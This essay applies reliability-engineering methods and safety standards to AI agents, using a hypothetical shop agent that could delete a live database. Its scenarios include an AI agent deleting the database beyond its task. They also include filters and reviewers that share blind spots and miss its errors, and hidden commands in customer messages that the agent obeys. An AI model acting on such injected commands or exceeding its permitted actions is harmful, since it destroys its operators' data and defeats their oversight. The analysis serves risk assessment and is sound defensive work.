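The script had the lowest Fussell-Vesely value, but testing it avoids the most expected losses per dollar. With $1,500, the shop should buy the first two items, which reduce expected losses from 60 to 41. With $6,500, it can also retrain the filter, which reduces them to 21. Retraining then avoids 20 losses rather than the 25 it would avoid on its own, because the reviewer would already have caught some of the errors the new filter stops. The shop should therefore recalculate the benefit of the remaining items after each purchase.

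Buying in order of value for money can miss the best choice when items can't be bought in part. A shop with exactly $5,000 would do best to spend it all on the filter, which avoids 25 losses, because the two cheaper items together avoid only 19.

If each deletion costs three million dollars, even the better model would pay for itself in about five weeks. The ranking order matters only when money or staff time is short.

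### What a nuclear plant may relax

US nuclear regulations traditionally called equipment "safety-related" if a plant needed it to withstand a fixed set of imagined accidents. Such equipment had to meet special requirements for quality assurance, testing and documentation. Later risk assessments revealed that some of it had little effect on safety, while some equipment without the label mattered a great deal. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded with a rule known as 10 CFR 50.69, which it published in the NRC's *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components* (2004). The rule lets operators who choose to use it sort their equipment into four classes:

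| | Important to safety | Of low importance |
|---|---|---|
| "Safety-related" | Class 1: keep the special requirements | Class 3: replace many of them with lighter ones |
| Not "safety-related" | Class 2: confirm that care matches importance | Class 4: no special requirements |

eCFR's *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components*, the government's online copy of the rule, still requires operators to have "reasonable confidence" that Class 3 equipment would work in an accident, to inspect and test it periodically, and to correct faults promptly. Operators must also review the sorting at least once every two refuelling outages.

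The *10 CFR 50.69 SSC Categorization Guideline* (2005), from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, makes a component a candidate for the important classes if its Fussell-Vesely value exceeds 0.005 or its risk achievement worth exceeds 2. For common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several similar components, the limit on risk achievement worth is 20. In the guide's example, a valve has a risk achievement worth of only 1.7 by itself, but the risk is 54 times as high if it and two similar valves all fail to open, so all three count as important.

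A component gets a low rating only if the risk calculations, a separate check on layers of protection and a panel of plant experts all support it. The panel may raise a rating but may not lower one set by the main analyses. Engineers then check that the total risk would stay within the regulator's limits if every low-rated component became three to five times less reliable at once.

Some of these precautions address problems that the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards raised with the NRC in *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000). Components that are unimportant individually may be important as a group, and a risk model that omits fires or human error will distort every ranking. The committee also called the choice of limits somewhat arbitrary and said their relation to the risk of core damage was unknown. The limits in the 2005 guide came from earlier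 applications, which does not really answer that objection, but the final check on total risk makes the exact limits less important.

*Delivering the Nuclear Promise*, an article by Structural Integrity, an engineering firm that serves the nuclear industry, estimates that operators can move 75 per cent of safety-related components into the low class. This would save a lot of effort, but it would make plants safer only if staff spent the time saved on the remaining quarter.

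The NRC's proposal *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would take the idea further by letting some applicants match quality assurance to each component's contribution to risk. The agency issued the proposal in July 2026 and aimed to consider a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

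### When the filter and the reviewer miss the same things

The shop multiplied 0.1 by 0.5, which assumes that the reviewer is just as likely to catch an error that the filter missed as any other error. That assumption may be wrong, because the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment did worse on the commands that the automatic classifier had missed.

Suppose the shop's reviewer is a second language model, trained on much the same text as the filter. The reviewer still misses half of the agent's errors overall, but it misses 90 per cent of those that get past the filter. The chance of harm becomes 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.0001 = 0.001.

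| | Independent misses | Correlated misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm per night | 0.0006 | 0.001 |
| Filter: Fussell-Vesely | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Filter: risk achievement worth | 8.5 | 5.1 |
| Reviewer: Fussell-Vesely | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Reviewer: risk achievement worth | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Script: Fussell-Vesely | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Script: risk achievement worth | 1,667 | 1,000 |

The risk is two-thirds higher, although neither component's miss rate has changed. Improving the reviewer now seems slightly more worthwhile, but the reviewer hardly seems worth keeping, since removing it would raise the risk by only 10 per cent. Both results are correct, because a reviewer that caught the errors the filter misses would be very valuable, but the present one catches few of them. Giving it more time may achieve nothing if it only catches more of the errors that the filter already stops. The shop would probably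 gain more from a check that works differently, such as a fixed rule against deleting more than 100 records at once.

The agent and the filter can share blind spots too. If the shop measured the filter's miss rate of 0.1 on mistakes collected from other models, the rate for its own agent could be higher. If it were 0.3 and the reviewer still missed 90 per cent of what gets through, the chance of harm would be 0.0028, nearly five times the original estimate.

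Nuclear engineers can draw on records of common-cause failures, and the NRC's *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System* explains how to collect and classify them. The Nuclear Energy Institute also considers it "extremely unlikely" that a whole group of components would deteriorate together, because staff would notice the extra failures and act first. This reasoning applies poorly to software. CrowdStrike's faulty file disabled millions of machines in one day. If the shop's agent, filter and reviewer all run on the same language model, one update could change all three overnight. Tripling either the agent's error rate or the filter's miss rate would multiply the risk by 2.7, while tripling both would multiply it by almost eight.

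### Unknown rates and harm without a broken part

Military analysts could look up failure rates for electronic parts in a handbook. No such figure exists for a language model, because its error rate depends on what people ask it to do. A rate measured in March may also be wrong by June because of "version drift", which *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) lists among fifteen hidden ways such systems fail.

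Different tests of Claude Code's approval system found miss rates from 5.7 to 81 per cent. If the shop's filter could have any miss rate in that range, and misses are again assumed to be independent, the chance of harm would be between 0.0004 and 0.004 a night. The filter's Fussell-Vesely value would be between 0.74 and 0.98, making it a good candidate for improvement in either case. Its risk achievement worth would fall from 13 at the lowest miss rate to 1.2 at the highest, which is too wide a range to show how strictly the shop should protect it. The range of miss rates should be narrower for one well-defined task, but the calculation is still worth running at both ends before relying on a ranking.

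A more basic limitation is that all these methods start from the failure of some part. If the agent paid a fraudster under the shop's missing-parcel rule, the filter would allow the refund because the rule permits it, and the reviewer would see that the agent had followed the policy. The worksheet would have no row for this loss, and the risk model would give it a probability of zero. An analyst would have to start from the loss and ask how the system could produce it even when every part meets its specification.

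### Attempts to apply the methods to AI

Recent work mostly uses the worksheet from failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) but not its calculations. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes an "AI-FMEA" that links each failure mode to its typical causes, the signals that would reveal it and the controls that could limit it. It covers failures in data, models and tools, as well as organisational problems such as unclear rules about when to alert someone. Agents can also fail in planning and acting, and groups of agents can fail in communicating with one another.

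*From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) deliberately borrows strategies from nuclear safety that do not need probabilities. These include failure mode analysis, dividing a system into compartments so that damage cannot spread, and designing it to fail safely. For example, the shop could limit its agent to one day's orders without knowing how often the agent makes mistakes. This seems a sensible way to begin, but the shop cannot use it to decide whether to spend its next thousand dollars on the filter or the script.

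Other researchers use AI to do the analysis itself. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* reports that language models can help write worksheets faster and suggest new failure modes, but score severity, occurrence and detection inconsistently and need people to check them. *Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) found a similar weakness when language models did systems engineering. When asked to put bounds on a system's properties, they gave confident figures that had no analysis behind them and were sometimes absurd.

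## Setting engineering rigour by criticality level

Ranking components by risk requires failure rates, which nobody has for most software. Under safety standards, engineers instead grade a software function by how much harm its failure could cause and how much protection there is against that harm. The grade sets the level of rigour, meaning the analysis and testing developers must do.

### The military matrix

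The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012) describes such a scheme for military equipment. For most hazards, it combines the severity of an accident with its probability. For software, it replaces probability with the software's degree of control, because nobody can derive the failure probability of a single software function from historical data.

Severity has four categories. An accident is catastrophic if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. It is critical if it could cause a permanent partial disability, put three or more people in hospital, or cost between $1 million and $10 million. It is marginal if it could cost between $100,000 and $1 million, and negligible if it could cost less. The $10 million threshold for a catastrophic accident is one-hundredth of the financial threshold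 in California's law.

Control has five categories:

1. Autonomous: the software controls something that affects safety, and nothing can be counted on to detect a failure and step in before it does harm.
2. Semi-autonomous: the software has control, but independent safety mechanisms have time to step in. This category also covers displays that an operator must act on immediately to prevent an accident.
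3. Redundant fault-tolerant: someone or something else must complete the software's command, or the software supplies information for critical decisions. In both cases, redundant and independent mechanisms protect against each hazard.
4. Influential: the software informs an operator's decisions, but the operator does not have to act to avoid an accident.
5. No safety impact.

Engineers look up the two categories in a matrix to find the software criticality index, where 1 demands the most work.

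| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each index has a minimum set of tasks:

| Index | Required work | Risk recorded if the work is incomplete |
|---|---|---|
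| 1 | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth | High |
| 2 | Analyse requirements, architecture and design; test safety in depth | Serious |
| 3 | Analyse requirements and architecture; test safety in depth | Medium |
| 4 | Carry out safety-specific tests | Low |
| 5 | None | None |

The index does not estimate risk, so a function with an index of 1 may be very reliable. Its developers must still look hard for faults because its failure would do so much harm. If they skip some of the work, the programme manager must either pay to have it done or prepare a formal case for accepting the recorded risk.

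The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) divides the work into 13 tasks, from planning to support after release. The customer and the developer can adapt the tasks for each level of rigour if both approve.

### An autonomous agent and an advisory one

The standard was written for military systems, but it also covers financial losses, so its matrix can be applied to the online shop's nightly removal of old orders. Deleting the live database by mistake would cost three million dollars, which the standard classes as critical severity.

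In the autonomous version, the agent chooses the orders and deletes them itself. As at PocketOS, the deletion could finish before anyone stepped in. The function therefore belongs in control category 1 and has an index of 1, so the shop would have to analyse everything, including the code.

In the advisory version, the agent only recommends orders to delete. A clerk checks the list against the accounts, and a separate program blocks any deletion of more than 100 records. If these checks are independent, the function belongs in category 3 and has an index of 3, so the shop no longer has to analyse the design or the code.

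Adding a clerk who clicks "approve" would not alone justify category 3. If the shop's clerk were no more careful than the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment, the advisory version would be almost as dangerous as the autonomous one, but under a generous reading of the categories it would need much less work.

The shop could also reduce the severity by keeping separate backups. If these limited the loss to 60,000 dollars, even the autonomous version would have an index of 4 and need only safety-specific tests. But under the standard, anything that guards against a critical hazard is safety-critical, so the backup software would also need careful engineering.

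The standard ranks safeguards by how effective they usually are. Developers should first try to remove the hazard, then change the design to reduce the risk, then add safety devices, then warnings, and last, procedures and training. The standard advises against relying on procedures and training alone for catastrophic or critical hazards. For example, telling the clerk to be careful would not be enough to protect the shop's database.

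The 2012 edition, with one amendment, still appears to be in force. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), lists the amended version of September 2023 as the most current. In their Pentagon presentation, *MIL-STD-882E*, DeLuca and Vega (2024) explain that the amendment added the reduction of civilian harm. They also report that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, but that a new edition, 882F, would follow only if the group recommended it and a Pentagon council approved it. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (May 2026) still refers to 882E.

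### Grades for cars, aircraft and industry

The car standard ISO 26262 combines its ratings of severity, exposure and controllability into a single grade, the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A (the lowest) to D. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) reproduces the table for all 36 combinations of severity (S1 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4) and controllability (C1 to C3, where C3 is the hardest to control).

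The whole table can be reduced to a sum. An engineer adds the three numbers and reads off the grade:

| S + E + C | Grade | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | D | An airbag inflates without a crash |
| 9 | C | Some kinds of unintended braking |
| 8 | B | The brake lights fail |
| 7 | A | The rear lights fail on both sides |
| 6 or less | None | |

Only one combination is graded D, and half get no grade at all. Suppose a fault in a steering system could kill people (S3) in everyday driving (E4), but most drivers could correct it in time (C2). The sum is 9, so the grade is C. If the manufacturer removes the driver, controllability becomes C3 and the grade rises to D. Lohn expects automation to push some systems into higher grades for this reason.

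Adding the numbers lets low exposure offset high severity. A fatal and uncontrollable failure in a very rare driving situation scores 3 + 1 + 3 = 7, which is only an A. The military matrix does not include exposure, so an autonomous function that could cause a death in the same situation would have an index of 1. The car industry's method saves effort on rare situations, but it depends on a correct estimate of how rare they are.

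Aircraft software has levels from A to E under a standard called DO-178C, and here A is the highest. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, has safety integrity levels (SILs) from 1 to 4, with 4 the highest. Lohn compares the grades by their approximate target failure rates:

| Failures per hour | Aircraft | Cars | IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | A | | |
| 1 in 100 million | | D | SIL 4 |
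| 1 in 10 million | B | B and C | SIL 3 |
| 1 in 1 million | | A | SIL 2 |
| 1 in 100,000 | C | | SIL 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | D | | |

For equipment that operates only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown system, IEC 61508 instead limits failures per use, from about one in ten uses at SIL 1 to one in 10,000 at SIL 4.

Lohn warns against treating the grades simply as failure rates. DO-178C states that engineers cannot quantify the likelihood of a software error the way they quantify random hardware failures. A braking system may have a target failure rate, but engineers are given a list of tasks for its software, and completing them does not measure how often the software fails.

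### Splitting a top grade in two

Under ISO 26262, engineers can meet a D requirement with two independent B components, or a C requirement with an A and a B. This is much easier than building one component to the higher grade. For example, a car might brake hard automatically only if its camera and radar both detect an obstacle, so a false alarm from one of them would not trigger the brakes.

Approximate rates show that whether two B components together meet the D target depends heavily on how independent their failures are. Suppose each component gives a dangerous false alarm once in 10 million hours. If their failures were completely independent, both would fail in the same hour about once in 100 trillion hours, far less often than the D target allows. If one failure in ten affected both components, they would fail together once in 100 million hours, which only just meets the target. If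 half the failures affected both, the rate would be five times the target.

Two neural networks trained on similar pictures could easily share more than a tenth of their failures, as the shop's filter and reviewer did. Pairing a network with a simple radar rule is probably safer.

### Why learned components fit badly

The tasks at the top grades assume that people wrote the software's logic and can read it. For example, if a programmer writes a rule that blocks refunds above 50 dollars without a manager's approval, a reviewer can compare the rule with the shop's policy. A tester can change the amount and the approval separately to confirm that each affects the result. This kind of testing, called modified condition/decision coverage, is one of the methods engineers use to examine code at the highest military index.

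A neural network has no such rule. Its program performs nearly the same multiplications and additions for every input, so a single photograph can exercise nearly all the code. The network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of learned weights, and a reviewer cannot predict from reading them what it will do with the next photograph.

Learned systems also lack a complete specification to check against. Lohn explains that designers of conventional automatic braking decide in advance how the car will respond to its radar and speed readings. A learned system makes those decisions on the road, after testing and certification are over. Its developers can require it to recognise pedestrians but cannot list everything a pedestrian might look like.

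In *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, a study for the US Navy, Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021) imagined two robots that deliver hazardous packages and use a neural network to find the recipient at close range. Giving a package to the wrong person counts as a catastrophic accident. If a robot hands over the package on its own judgment, the network has an index of 1, and they think the required code analysis is probably impossible to complete.

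Their main remedy is to give the network less control by adding independent checks. This could move it to category 3 and an index of 2, which does not require code analysis. They acknowledge that this is difficult, because an AI system is often the only system that examines the data. If the new checks cannot catch the network's mistakes, the change reduces the required analysis without making the robots safer.

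A table in IEC 61508 lists artificial intelligence as "not recommended" for SIL 2 and above. Sovrano and Masetti (2022), in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability*, treat this as a practical ban in many critical industries. They say AI can make it harder to show that software is correct, simple, predictable and testable. They found similar restrictions in standards for railways, machinery and the process industry, but no mention of AI in ISO 26262.

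Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, read the entry more narrowly. They take "fault correction" to mean AI that changes how a control system works after something has gone wrong. The entry would then not cover a network that recognises railway signals as part of the system's normal operation. Their reading fits the wording better, but it does not help a developer much, because the concerns that Sovrano and Masetti list apply to such a network whether or not the table covers it.

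### Are a network's errors random?

Braband and Schäbe propose treating the errors of a learned system as random failures. If a train's control system is allowed to fail dangerously at most once in 10 million hours, its designers could reserve part of that allowance for the learned system and the rest for the hardware. They would then have to show that the learned system stays within its share.

Khlaaf rejects this kind of calculation. Hardware parts fail at random as they wear out or suffer radiation damage, but software failures are systematic, meaning that the same cause produces the same failure until someone changes the design. She argues that measuring software as if it failed at random is technically infeasible and does not reveal the design problems behind the failures. She recommends building on broader methods such as MIL-STD-882E.

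Both positions are partly right. A trained network with fixed weights normally gives the same answer to the same image, so its errors are systematic. But the images it receives vary unpredictably, so it can still have a meaningful error rate for a given mix of images. That rate stops being valid when the mix changes. A network tested only on dry roads has no known error rate in snow, and a change of supplier could put a new type of signal in front of every train on the same day.

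The error rate also has to be extremely low if every mistake is dangerous. Lohn calculates that a system processing ten images a second would need an accuracy of 99.999997 per cent, or one error in 36 million images, to reach even the lowest aviation target of one failure in 1,000 hours. Real systems can tolerate more errors if they compare several images before acting, but consecutive images are similar, so a network that misreads one may well misread the next.

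### Low grades, guards and new tasks

The simplest approach is to use AI only where a failure would do little harm. This adds little risk, but it also rules out uses in which AI might prevent accidents. Lohn suggests limiting the operating conditions instead, for example by keeping driverless cars in places with dry, sunny weather. This lowers exposure and keeps the network closer to the conditions in which its developers tested it.

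A more flexible response is to put a simple guard around the AI. The shop's limit of 100 deletions is one example, and the guard could also block the deletion of any order less than seven years old. Engineers can read these rules and test every condition, so they can develop the guard to a high grade and the agent to a lower one.

The guard must count deletions over the whole night, because an agent could otherwise delete the database 100 records at a time. A guard also works only for dangers that people can describe in simple terms, and no short rule can distinguish an honest report of a missing parcel from a fraudulent one. For the Navy's imagined robots, a guard would need separate evidence of the recipient's identity, perhaps a code typed into a keypad.

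Standards bodies have also begun to write tasks specifically for learned components. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, divides AI technology into three classes:

- Class I: existing safety standards are enough.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that fill the gap.
- Class III: nobody has yet identified a sufficient set of methods.

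ISO/IEC TR 5469 also takes into account how closely the AI is involved in safety. A network that controls the brakes raises different problems from one that only helps engineers design them. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it offers guidance and sets no requirements. In 2025, committees were drafting a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is meant to set requirements.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies to AI in road vehicles and supplements ISO 26262. Developers following it have to derive safety requirements for the AI component, manage its training and test data as carefully as other parts of the design, monitor it after release, and argue that their evidence is sufficient. This replaces some tasks unsuitable for AI with relevant ones, but developers still have to decide how much data and testing is enough. The document is also provisional, and ISO normally reviews documents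 of this type after three years.

### Criticality levels made for AI

Germany's Data Ethics Commission, an advisory body to the federal government, proposed grading algorithmic systems in October 2019. It defined criticality by the likelihood and severity of harm. Severity includes the rights at stake, the number of people affected, and harm to society that may exceed the sum of individual harms. The commission proposed five levels:

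1. Negligible potential for harm: no special measures. AlgorithmWatch's *Germany’s data ethics commission releases 75 recommendations with EU-wide application in mind* gives drink dispensers as an example.
2. Some potential for harm: measures such as a published risk assessment and checks after release.
3. Regular or significant potential for harm: possibly a licence before use.
4. Serious potential for harm: possibly a live connection through which regulators can monitor the system at all times.
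5. Untenable potential for harm: a complete or partial ban.

The commission also distinguished three degrees of control. A system may inform a human decision, restrict it so much that the person has little real choice, or act without any human decision. The second degree covers systems where, for example, a clerk formally approves deletions but has no time or information to question them. The commission warned that systems of this kind can influence people's lives almost as much as fully automated ones.

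The commission gave no numbers to separate "significant" from "serious" harm and left the detailed criteria to legislators. Its levels mainly determine what regulators and the public can see, rather than what engineers must analyse, as the military index does.

TÜV Austria, a testing and certification company, worked with researchers in Linz to adapt the idea to engineering. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021) describes four criticality levels and about 200 requirements. The worst consequence of any kind determines the level.

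| Level | Examples of possible harm | Development standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No injury, loss of confidential data or ethical concern | Basic competence |
| 2 | Limited, temporary injury; brief loss of non-critical services | Industry standards and best practice |
| 3 | Death; severe financial consequences | Processes beyond normal best practice |
| 4 | Many deaths; loss of information that threatens an organisation's existence | As level 3, with formal validation of every component |

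At level 1, developers must show that ordinary software could not do the job well enough. At level 2, they must also test the system in realistic conditions with entirely new data. At level 3, an independent party must supervise that test. A certificate lasts three years, with yearly checks. Developers need a further audit if they change the model.

In 2021 TÜV Austria offered certificates only for the lower criticality levels, 1 and 2, and only for supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. It excluded reinforcement learning partly because nobody knows the correct answer for each action. The shop's agent would be excluded for its potential harm and probably for its training method too.

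### The EU's high-risk category

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including critical infrastructure and employment. The Act also treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in regulated products such as machinery. Developers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and provide for human oversight.

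Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed these duties for Annex III systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). They will apply to AI built into regulated products from August 2028. Mills adds that the duties have not changed, and that the separate requirement to tell people when they are dealing with AI took effect on schedule in August 2026.

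The European Commission had proposed the delay partly because the technical standards that would explain how to comply were late. Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are largely cosmetic and that the EU has only gained time. She considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive. The extra time could still help if the standards arrive before the new dates, because developers would know what work to do.

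A purpose-based list is easier to apply than a calculation of severity and control, but it can misdirect effort. A program that ranks job applicants normally counts as high-risk, even at a small company. The shop's agent probably does not, although it could destroy a three-million-dollar database. The list reflects a concern for people's rights, so it gives less weight to a financial loss to the shop. The Act partly accounts for control by exempting certain listed systems that do not materially influence a decision.

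Sovrano and Masetti also point out that the Act conflicts with IEC 61508, a standard that engineers in electricity, gas and water supply commonly follow. The Act, which was still a proposal when they wrote, allows AI as a safety component in those industries if it meets the requirements, but IEC 61508 advises against AI for many of the same functions. A system could therefore be legal but hard to justify to a safety assessor.

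### Rigour as a substitute for measurement

More rigorous engineering does not guarantee more reliable software. MIL-STD-882E includes no failure data to show that software with a software criticality index of 1 fails less often than software with an index of 2. Developers could complete every task and still miss a serious fault, or carefully verify the wrong requirement, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX.

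Auditors may also end up checking documents instead of software. Winter and colleagues say it is often more constructive for an audit to confirm that a process exists than to verify that it is correct. That may be realistic, but it rewards a company for having a procedure, whether or not the procedure works.

The classification can be biased because a lower grade saves the developer money. A shop that wanted to avoid the work required for index 1 could describe a hurried clerk as an independent check. An outside reviewer should test that claim, for instance by adding some harmful deletions to the clerk's list and counting how many the clerk stops.

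In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) defend rigour throughout development. They argue that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions from the start, not simply because the aircraft did not crash in tests. They criticise safety cases for advanced AI that rely mainly on finding no problem just before release. They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what its writers already believed.

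Testing cannot replace this work at the highest grades. Braband and Schäbe put the requirement for SIL 4 at 300 million hours of operation without a failure, or about 34,000 years for a single system. Analysis can quickly find a fault that might take centuries to appear in use. Aviation's safety record suggests that the approach works for conventional software, although backup systems, trained pilots and accident investigations also contribute to that record.

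The defence is weaker for learned components. Careful review of a refund limit written in code largely shows reviewers what the program will do, but careful training doesn't give the same assurance about a network's behaviour. Two networks trained by the same process on the same data, but with different random starting weights, can fail on different inputs. Developers therefore need direct evidence about the finished network as well as evidence of a good process.

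Setting rigour by criticality level still seems the best available way to divide engineering effort when nobody knows the failure rates, but it would be a mistake to treat a grade as a measurement. If a company entered a failure rate of one in 100 million hours into its risk model because a supplier had followed the tasks for ASIL D, every ranking based on that figure would rest on an assumption.

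Companies could test that assumption by recording which dangerous faults each task uncovers and how often software at each grade fails in use. Code analysis would be worth the effort if it kept uncovering faults that the tests had missed. If it uncovered almost none, the same engineers might prevent more harm by examining the requirements or building a better guard.

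## Testing for failures too rare to observe

A company can measure how often its software fails only if there are enough failures to count. At one deletion in ten million conversations, the shop's agent would probably delete nothing in its first year. An agent with ten times that failure rate would also have about a 30 per cent chance of deleting nothing that year, so the shop could not tell from a clean record which agent it had.

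### The rule of three

A clean record does set an upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers usually reject any value of *p* that would produce such a clean run less than 5 per cent of the time, so the largest value they cannot reject satisfies

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

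When *p* is small, the left side is close to e^(−*np*). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, which gives

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

If a system completes *n* trials without failing, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The table uses this rule to show how much failure-free testing is needed to support a given claim about the failure rate.

| Claim | Failure-free testing needed | Time |
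|---|---|---|
| The shop's agent deletes the database in fewer than 1 in 10 million conversations | 30 million conversations | 25 years at the shop's volume |
| The same, for 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion conversations | 2,500 years |
| An aircraft system fails less than once in 1 billion hours | 3 billion hours | 342,000 years for one system, or 34 years for 10,000 |
| A car is involved in less than one death per 100 million miles | 300 million miles | Nearly 14 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph |

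The same rule gives the 300 million hours that Braband and Schäbe require for SIL 4.

After a year and 1.2 million conversations without a deletion, the shop could conclude only that deletions happen in fewer than one in 400,000 conversations. If each deletion costs three million dollars, the expected loss could still be as high as 750,000 dollars a month.

One failure during the test raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the tester needs over 50 per cent more trials to support the original claim. Measuring a failure rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a limit. The random error of an estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of failures observed, so an error of 10 per cent requires about 100 failures. For a failure rate of one in a billion, Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) estimate in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* that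 100 billion trials are needed.

The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the system stays the same. If the shop updated its agent every three months, a 25-year test would cover a hundred versions of it.

### What 271 million driverless miles show

Kalra and Paddock applied this kind of arithmetic to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of Rarity" for Autonomous Vehicles*, cite them for the estimate that a car as safe as a human driver would be involved in a death about once in 100 million miles. Demonstrating that level of safety on ordinary roads would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, depending on how precise the claim is. For example, measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take nearly 10 billion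 miles at the human rate.

No test fleet could cover such distances in 2016. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. This is enough to answer some questions about injuries. Waymo's cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82 per cent. Over the full distance, they were in about 183 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 1,024. With this many crashes, random variation could change the estimated reduction by only about three percentage points.

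The data are detailed enough to compare types of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96 per cent, compared with 48 per cent for rear-end injury crashes.

Errors in the comparison are a bigger concern than chance. Waymo must report any crash in which someone alleges an injury, while the human figures come from police reports. US regulators estimate that police never hear of 32 per cent of injury crashes, so Waymo raised the human injury rate to account for them. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74 per cent. Waymo also adjusted the human rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but not for the time of day. The human drivers include drunk and distracted ones. The comparison leaves out freeways, and Quartz (2026), reporting on an earlier version of the data, notes that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.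 Even fairly large errors would not eliminate the reduction, but it applies only to those roads.

Waymo reports a 95 per cent reduction in crashes that caused a serious injury or death, or 55 fewer crashes. These figures imply about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Because three is a small number, the true rate could plausibly correspond to anything from one to nine crashes over the same distance. Even nine would be a reduction of about 84 per cent.

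The headline figures combine deaths and serious injuries. At one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have been involved in two or three deaths over this distance. Even if Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crashes, the rule of three would give an upper limit of one per 90 million miles for their rate, which is slightly above the human average and so does not rule it out. That average also covers rural roads and freeways, so it may be the wrong comparison for city streets. The large fall in serious injuries makes a high death rate unlikely, unless the few bad crashes that remain are unusually deadly.

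Waymo could collect these miles only by putting its cars into service. It uses the results to check its earlier judgments and relies on a safety case to decide whether each new version is ready. A regulator deciding whether to allow a new vehicle, or a first winter of driving in a snowy city, needs evidence that does not take 300 million miles to collect.

### Importance sampling

Most test miles provide little information about crashes because nothing that happens during them could easily cause one. Liu and Feng call this the curse of rarity. As dangerous events become rarer, testers and the algorithms that train self-driving cars need far more data to learn about them.

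If testers know which situations are critical, they can produce those situations more often than they occur naturally and then correct the result. This method is called importance sampling. Let *p*(*x*) be the natural probability of a situation *x*, and *q*(*x*) the probability with which the tester generates it. Each failure counts as

*w*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) ÷ *q*(*x*)

instead of as one. Adding up these weights and dividing by the number of tests gives the estimated failure rate.

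Suppose the shop's agent deletes the live database only if an employee has labelled it as a test copy. This affects one conversation in 100,000, and the agent then deletes the database once in 100 times, so the overall rate is one in ten million. The shop builds a simulator in which half of all conversations involve a mislabelled database:

1. It runs 10,000 simulated conversations, about 5,000 of them with the wrong label.
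2. The agent deletes the database about 50 times.
3. Each deletion has a weight of 0.00001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.00002.
4. The estimate is 50 × 0.00002 ÷ 10,000, or one in ten million.

The random error is about 14 per cent. Ordinary testing would need 500 million conversations, 50,000 times as many, to get an error that small.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions, as long as the simulator can produce every situation that leads to a failure. But a single estimate can still be far too low. Suppose deletions have a second cause: one customer message in a million contains a hidden command to delete the database, and the agent obeys half of these. The true rate is then six in ten million. The simulator produces such messages at their natural frequency, so 10,000 tests have only about a 1 per cent chance of including one. The shop would almost always get an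 estimate of one in ten million, with the same reassuringly small error of 14 per cent. In rare cases, a hidden command in a correctly labelled conversation would cause a deletion, and the estimate would rise to about one in 5,000. The shop runs the test only once, so it is unlikely to get one of the rare high estimates that make the average correct.

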